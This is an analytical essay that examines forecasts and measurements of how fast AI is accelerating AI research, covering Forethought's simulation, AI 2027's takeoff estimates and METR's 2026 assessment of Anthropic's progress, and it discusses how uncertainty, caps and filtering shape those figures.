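Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who wrote the Forethought paper, simulated what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. They assumed AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and they drew four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
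| Initial software research speedup | 2x | 8x | 32x | Log-uniform |
| Returns to software research ($r$) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Orders of magnitude left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |
| Doublings of research pace per doubling of parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

The median of 1.2 for $r$ is a product of best guesses. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They doubled it because better training methods make models more capable as well as cheaper, then multiplied by 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run, which gave about 4. They cut this to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware. Finally, they cut it by about 30%, to 1.2, because returns worsen as software improves.

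If six numbers were independent and each had an error factor of 1.5, their product would have an error factor of 2.7, so a range of three times higher or lower seems reasonable. But leaving out only the doubling for capability would put the median at 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

Davidson and Houlden reported their results as threshold probabilities. "Years of progress" means years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, half of which they attribute to software:

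| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and could be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm.

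The last part of that conclusion follows from the assumed limits. Davidson and Houlden equate one order of magnitude with one year of recent progress, so no draw allows more than 16 years of progress. In 40% of draws the limit is below ten years, so ten years of progress is impossible at any speed. In about three in ten of the remaining draws, ten years of progress happens within one year.

The range for the limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden guessed that AI training would be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, then listed seven ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and fewer physical constraints than the brain. They guessed that having more training data than a brain gets would give a gain of 10x to 100,000x. Multiplying the low ends of the seven guesses together, and then the high ends, gives their range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude.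 They cut the top to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

This method made the range too wide for five independent factors. If the seven guesses were independent 90% ranges, their product would run from about 6.5 to 11.4 orders of magnitude. Adding the gap between AI and human learning would bring the total to about 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, and the chance of a limit below ten years would fall from 40% to about 7%. But the same people made all seven guesses, so a shared error could justify the wider range. Overlap between the gains would lower both ends.

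### A range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years

In *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) instead estimated how long humans would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI help or extra compute. They then divided that time by an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is the same quantity as the software research speedup.

| Step | Human-only time, median | 80% range | Multiplier during the step |
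|---|---|---|---|
| Best human coder to best human AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 |
| Best human AI researcher to an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 |
| That AI researcher to AI vastly better than humans at every cognitive task | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 |

The million years comes from an uncertain exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it would take ten years of research to match a typical researcher at an AI company and about five more (80% range: one to 25 years) to match the best one. In the central case, cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large on a log scale, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years.

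The last step is $J$ times as large again, where $J$ has a median of 1.5 and an 80% range of 0.3 to 7.5. If $k$ is the growth factor of 1.5 and $E$ is the research already done, then

$$\text{human-only years} = E\left(k^{2J} - 1\right).$$

The median inputs give 80 years, close to the simulated median of 95. The high ends give very different answers:

| Years from typical to best researcher | $J$ = 1.5 | $J$ = 7.5 |
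|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 years | 15,000 years |
| 25 | 18,000 years | 62 billion years |

Since $J$ is lognormal and appears in an exponent, the mean number of years is infinite. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but that average would keep jumping as more draws were added. The median and other percentiles are the only useful summaries.

The multiplier then shortens the time. At a constant 250, 95 years of human research would take about four and a half months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the multiplier rise exponentially to 2,000 during the step, which gives

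$$\frac{95}{250} \times \frac{1 - 1/8}{\ln 8} = 0.16 \text{ years},$$

or about two months. The published 80% range is 0.01 years to more than 100. Dividing by a large multiplier makes the median look fast, but the range stays enormous relative to the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the multipliers no uncertainty of their own, which they list as a limitation. If the multipliers were ten times too high, the two months would become 19.

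They think the million-year end is probably too high, although they find it conceivable that software progress would nearly stop without more training compute. For the previous step, three professional forecasters gave a median of 11.5 years, not far from the formula's 19, but the top of their range was 27 years instead of 380. This suggests that the formula exaggerates the tail. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes the reasoning behind the last step as too informal and confusing to interpret.

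Overestimates also compound when many factors are multiplied. For AI as good as the best human researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed seven further effects on research speed, such as smaller experiments and better research taste, and multiplied them by the 5x they expected from automated coding to get 417x. Two methods based on surveys gave 26x and 24x, and they chose 25x because 417x felt too high. Overestimating each of the seven effects by 50% would be enough to explain the difference, since 1.5^7 is about 17. In an earlier survey about a similar scenario, five AI company researchers gave direct estimates that averaged about 5x, but their estimates for separate effects multiplied to about 14x.

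### Do such simulations deserve any weight?

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal criticized the companion model, which forecast when AI would outperform the best human coders. The model extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon. In many of its runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal considered this a sign of a bad model, and pointed out that many other curves fit the same few data points and lead to very different dates.

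In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters argued that how easily the time horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting point should come with a longer first doubling. Reaching 15 minutes from 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 doublings, so the first would take about 16 years and the whole series about 163. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the forecasters had little evidence for making each doubling 10% shorter than the last. At 5%, the wait from 15 minutes would be 90 months instead of 45.

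titotal also found that running the model backward gave past research speedups below 1x, as if AI had been slowing research down. The forecasters traced this to a bug. Halfway between a speedup of 1.1x and one of 8.5x, their code gave 3.06x. They had meant to interpolate the gain above 1x, which gives 1.87x. Fixing it moved the median date by about nine months. Together with corrections from another critic and some of their own, it moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

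That mistake was in the formula connecting the inputs, so no range on the inputs would have covered it. This is a good reason to check a model against the past before trusting its percentiles.

titotal's broader objection is that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. The forecasters replied in the same *Response* that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone considering law school has to guess whether AI will change the profession before the degree pays off, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it won't. They think "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone.

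Critics similarly said that the Forethought paper's equations and simulation made it seem to contain more evidence than it did. Davidson replied that precise assumptions are easier to check and change, and that the predictions would have been worse without the simulation. He conceded that the limits on software were especially uncertain and added a warning about guesswork to the top of the paper.

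Davidson is right that the simulation makes the argument easier to inspect. Readers can find the 40% of draws that rule out ten years of progress only because the paper publishes its ranges. But the critics are right that a figure of 18% looks like a measurement, and that many readers will never see the seven guesses behind it.

### Ceilings and floors

A limit on how high a quantity can go affects its mean far more than its median. Suppose the five-factor product can't exceed some cap, and every draw above the cap counts as the cap itself:

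| Cap | Mean, independent factors | Mean, fully correlated factors | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8x | 69.9x | 7.6x |
| 1,000x | 11.8x | 51x | 7.6x |
| 100x | 11.7x | 24x | 7.6x |

If the factors were fully correlated, an analyst who reported only the mean could get almost any answer between 24x and 70x by changing the cap. The chance of exceeding 50x would be 19% whichever cap they chose.

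In Forethought's simulation, the limit on software takes effect gradually. Each doubling of software lowers $r$ by a fixed amount, until $r$ reaches zero at the limit. Progress in a draw that starts at 1.2 begins to slow after a sixth of the doublings, when $r$ falls below 1, while progress in one that starts at 3.6 keeps accelerating for 72% of them. Forethought acknowledges that returns could worsen much sooner, or hold up until software is close to the limit.

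They also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before automating it completely. Because this version starts earlier, they gave it a higher $r$ and more distant limits. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rose from 17% to 32%. Estimates of the more extreme outcome depend much more on assumptions that nobody can test yet.

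There may also be a minimum time that each round of AI self-improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one improvement to the next in the feedback loop. The endless series of doublings fits into a finite time only because the later ones take almost no time. But a company has to design, train and test an improvement before using it. If each loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many loops fit into a year, and AI can't reach infinite capability by any fixed date, however much each loop adds.

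Growth could still be faster than exponential without the runaway that the simplest equations predict. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while generation times fall, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they stop falling, and then level off near a ceiling.

For example, suppose the first doubling of software takes 100 days. With an $r$ of 3.6 and no limit on how short a doubling can be, software would become infinitely good after 254 days. If no doubling can take less than ten days, the doubling time reaches that floor after five doublings, and software improves about 260,000-fold in the first year. With an $r$ of 1.2, software doubles only four times in that year, and the floor makes no difference because even the fourth doubling takes 71 days.

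A floor therefore removes the most extreme draws without changing the middle of the distribution. Generation times are also easier to observe than the ultimate limits of software, since companies know how long their training runs take. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

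## Checking the estimate against measured progress

Researchers can also measure a company's progress directly, without multiplying factors, by tracking how fast its models' test scores rise. Anthropic let METR do this between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

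METR took no payment for the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

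### The index behind the 2x

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together. In a simple version, a model with capability $C$ taking a benchmark with difficulty $D$ gets an expected score of

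$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C - D)}},$$

where $k$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. Two models that took different benchmarks can therefore go on the same scale, as long as other models link the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

To detect an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divide the second slope by the first. METR put the break in October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9x (95% interval: 1.5x to 2.8x). The recent slope is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15.

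That interval allows for noise in the scores but not for other ways of doing the analysis. METR tried several, and they gave ratios from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7x to 1.9x. With only the public models, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Under this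 reading, the continuing pace is 1.63x, since the jump happens only once.

Saturation also makes the index less reliable. Under the formula above, a small gain in capability raises a 98% score only about a thirteenth as much as it raises a 50% score. METR warns that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks are near their ceilings, and that progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

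Readers can't check most of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic withheld it because publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the figure.

### What is 80% of a doubling?

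METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. This could mean two different things. A doubling is a gain of 100%, so AI's share could be a gain of 80%, which makes progress 1.8x as fast. Or the 80% could apply to the logarithm:

$$2^{0.8} = 1.74.$$

The logarithmic version is easier to use in a chain because the causes multiply. AI contributes a factor of 1.74 and everything else contributes $2^{0.2}$, or 1.15, for a product of 2. If we divide up the gain instead, the pace without AI would now be 1.2x the old pace. AI's 80% share then gives a speedup of 1.8x compared with the old pace, but 1.67x compared with what today's pace would be without AI.

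These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's two figures. In each cell below, the first number takes the share of the gain and the second takes the share of the logarithm:

| Measured acceleration | 50% due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x / 1.14x | 1.24x / 1.23x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.5x / 1.41x | 1.8x / 1.74x | 2x |
| 3x | 2x / 1.73x | 2.6x / 2.41x | 3x |

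Suppose 1.3x to 3x is a 90% range for the total acceleration, and 60% to 100% is a 90% range for AI's share of it. Multiplying the logarithm of the total by AI's share gives AI's contribution a median of about 1.7x and a 90% range of about 1.2x to 2.5x. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the total. Knowing AI's share exactly would remove only about 15% of the variance in the logarithm of AI's contribution.

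Anthropic's doubling threshold applies to the total pace, so the figure to compare with it is METR's 2x rather than the 1.74x.

METR's 80% also describes the current acceleration, not the whole year's, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. The chain's best guesses were 1.27x for spring 2026 and 2.0x for October 2026. If AI made almost no difference in October 2025, those guesses imply an average of about 1.4x over the following year. The index rose at 1.9 times its old rate over that year, so by this estimate too, other factors probably helped, unless AI was already speeding up research more than the chain implies.

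nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun in 2024, suggests what that might be. The slope of the frontier roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because the agents of that time were too weak.

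If this is right, AI's share could be far below 60%, and the range of 1.2x to 2.5x is too high. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders have to weigh its judgment against a pattern in public data. METR's access to the internal figures is a good reason to favor its view of the present, but nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speedup began is still quite plausible.

### Forecasts that were too low

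Few forecasters expected a speedup this large. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project interpret METR's figures as a 1.7x speedup due to AI. The project had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November 2026. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. With Greenblatt's constants, that range corresponds to a labor uplift of 1.4x to 2.0x, while an overall speedup of 1.7x requires a labor uplift of 3.7x.

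The AI Futures Project's simulation drew uncertain parameters at random instead of using point estimates, and the 4% came from the resulting distribution. But every draw used the same equations, and the forecasters had chosen the parameter ranges themselves, so the simulation didn't account for the possibility that the equations or ranges were wrong.

One remedy is to give some weight to the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusts the simulation 80% and otherwise falls back on a vague guess that gives a 30% chance of 1.7x or more. The combined chance is

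$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 9.2\%,$$

more than double the simulation's figure. Two thirds of that comes from the vague guess, which is uncomfortable for anyone who built the simulation to avoid guessing.

The measurement might be wrong too. With the ranges above, there is about a 10% chance that AI's contribution is 1.3x or less, in which case Greenblatt's estimate was right or too high. A forecaster who had trusted the August simulation should combine the two sources of evidence. Suppose the earlier distribution was lognormal, with a median of 1.3x and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7x. Weighting each source by its precision (one divided by the variance of the logarithm) gives a new median of 1.4x and raises the chance of at least 1.7x only to 8%.

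Lifland and colleagues moved their estimate much further than that, because they concluded that their model was wrong. They checked both the parameters and the equations for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. How far someone should move from the model's estimate depends mostly on how much they trusted the model before. Moving at least somewhat seems right, since the measured value was among the model's least likely outcomes.

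### Keeping the histories that match

Each draw of the parameters produces a simulated history, with a speedup for every month and a date for each milestone. The forecasters then kept only the histories that matched a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 and looked at what happened next. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and it is one way to apply Bayes' rule to a model too complicated to solve with a formula.

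A small version with Greenblatt's chain shows how much filtering can change. As before, the labor exponent is 0.3, 0.55 or 0.7, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the software share is two thirds. The labor uplift has an error factor of 2. We keep only the draws in which overall progress is very close to 1.74x:

| Labor exponent | Weight before filtering | After, if the median uplift was 4x | After, if the median uplift was 8x |
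|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 2% | 69% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 75% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 22% | 3% |

With an exponent of 0.3, reaching 1.74x takes a labor uplift of 12x. That is very unlikely if the analyst's median estimate of the uplift is 4x, but not unusual if it is 8x. The same measurement of progress can therefore nearly rule out a severe compute bottleneck or make one the leading explanation, depending on what the analyst believed about staff productivity. Filtering also makes the two inputs correlated, so anyone who later samples them independently will lose the information the measurement added.

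The milestone that Lifland and colleagues focus on is the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

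| Method | Date of the research milestone |
|---|---|
| Simulation, filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

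The two dates in that row differ by two months, solely because one calculation accounts for parameter uncertainty. Filtering the full simulation changed the date by more than that. It gave an earlier date because AI already had better research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) in most of the simulated histories that passed the filter, and because the full simulation includes further speedup from automation.

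When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the milestone came later, because speedups in the histories that matched the latest measurement alone had typically grown faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months. The 1.2x is close to the 1.27x that the chain gave for that spring. An analyst who filters only on the latest figure can easily keep histories with the wrong earlier speedups.

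Filtering has two other weaknesses. The surviving histories come from the edge of the original distribution, where there was the least evidence for the parameter values. Filtering also can't add anything that the equations leave out. If reasoning training caused part of the speedup but the simulation didn't include it, the surviving draws would match the speedup only by using parameters that exaggerate AI's contribution, and the forecast would carry that exaggeration into 2027.

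The spread of dates in the table also understates the uncertainty, because nearly all the methods use data from one company and so share the errors in that data.

### From 2x back to labor uplift

The chain can also start from measured progress. Cotra begins with the doubling of overall progress, estimates how much faster software research must have gone, and then estimates the labor uplift that produced the speedup.

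Cotra widens the earlier range for the software speedup behind a doubling from 2.5x–3x to 2x–3x, because METR's figure and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, the labor uplift is the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x.

Cotra then raises this to about 10x, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The size of this last step depends on how long the fast pace has lasted. Suppose software normally triples in a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After three months it is four and a half months ahead, or 1.51 times as good as it would have been. With Forethought's central value of 1.2 for the returns to software research, maintaining that pace then takes $1.51^{1/1.2}$, or 1.41, times the research input. Total input has to be 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5, times normal, and squaring that gives a labor uplift of 12x,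 compared with 6.25x without this step. After six months at the fast pace, the uplift would be 25x.

10x is a reasonable middle figure, but the range around it is very wide. The next table leaves out the last step and carries METR's range through the other steps. It uses a software share of 0.55 and a labor exponent of 0.5, with a 25% chance that the exponent is 0.3 and a 25% chance that it is 0.7.

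| Quantity | Cotra's figure | Median with ranges | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall progress speedup | 2x | 2x | 1.3x to 3x |
| Software research speedup | 2x to 3x | 2.8x | 1.5x to 4.6x |
| Labor uplift | 4x to 9x | 8x | 2.3x to about 80x |

The top of the estimated range is about 35 times the bottom, although the range for overall progress covers little more than a factor of two. If the calculation started from 1.74x, the part of that progress due to AI, the median would fall to 5.5x, but the ratio of top to bottom would stay about the same.

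Cotra's 10x is close to the informal 12x from Anthropic staff, and the forward chain's 2.0x for October matches METR's measurement. However, a range of 2.3x to 80x would have included almost any figure the staff might have given. The chain is consistent with the data, but this agreement is very weak evidence for any particular exponent.

### Did more research compute do part of the work?

The backward chain assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than it would have anyway. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers this unlikely. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment they run becomes more valuable, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

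With Greenblatt's exponents and a constant price for compute, a company whose labor uplift is $K$ should also increase its research compute by a factor of $K$:

$$\text{software research speedup} = K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K.$$

On a log scale, labor then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. If we split METR's 80% in the same proportion, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. If the pace of progress doubled, AI's own contribution would be $2^{0.44}$, or 1.36x, instead of 1.74x.

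METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. Staff quotations are consistent with this reply. One researcher called the team "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, includes this quotation and Tadepalli's answers to several objections.

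The most serious objection is that the price isn't constant. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training runs and paying customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. If compute grew by a factor of only $K^x$, labor's share of the combined effect would be

$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45x}.$$

| Growth of research compute | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration | AI's contribution to a doubling |
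|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ (the full adjustment) | 55% | 44% | 1.36x |
| $K^{0.5}$ | 71% | 57% | 1.48x |
| $K^{0.31}$ | 80% | 64% | 1.56x |
| None | 100% | 80% | 1.74x |

According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Slow reallocation could have the same effect, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because AI companies think constantly about how to divide their compute. Labor's exponent could also be much larger than 0.55, but companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that the exponent is lower if anything.

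Davidson (2026), who co-wrote Forethought's simulation, disagrees in *Updates from METR report*, saying that only labor growth has accelerated while compute has kept growing at its old rate. He therefore counts the doubling as evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, though he thinks one could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right, that inference fails, because even under a strict bottleneck, research can speed up when labor and compute grow together.

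Public data can't show whether compute for experiments has grown faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the company's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Steady fourfold growth was already part of the earlier pace of progress, so it can't explain an acceleration by itself, but the share of compute going to experiments could have risen. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which is a somewhat different question, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Monthly figures for experiment compute since 2024 would show whether its growth sped up.

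If the reported labor uplift of 8x is accurate and research compute also grew eightfold beyond its old trend, software research would have gone 8x faster and overall progress about 4.9x faster, well above METR's range. With no extra compute, the same uplift would have made overall progress 2.0x faster. If compute grows in step with the labor uplift, an uplift of only 2.8x is enough to double overall progress, so Tadepalli's explanation works best if staff greatly overstate how much AI helps them. Rapidly worsening returns could also reconcile the figures.

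Part of the dispute is about what to credit to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited the extra experiments to AI because they became worthwhile only with its help. That is fair when estimating how much AI has changed Anthropic's pace. But the smaller figure, which leaves those experiments out, is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed by definition. The smaller figure would also strengthen the case for the limits on research compute that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

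### Reporting a figure close to 2

When Anthropic said "not yet by a factor of 2" in August, its private central estimate was just under 2. It did say publicly that it had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were no longer picking up improvements (Benzinga, 2026). METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa recounts.

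METR's companion review agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even if they had crossed the threshold. METR describes that threshold as an early warning, and an early warning is of little use if a company waits until it is sure the threshold has been crossed.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and by November 10 it had declared the threshold met. But METR's figures for Anthropic's pace had hardly changed, from 1.97x in the private August report to 1.9x in November.

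Suppose a company's estimate of its speedup has an error factor of 1.5. The company can be 90% sure that the true speedup is below 2x only if its best guess is about 1.5x or less, and 90% sure that it is above 2x only if its best guess is at least 2.7x. If the best guess falls between those two figures, a company that reports only which side of 2x it is on has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so readers also need the estimate and its range.
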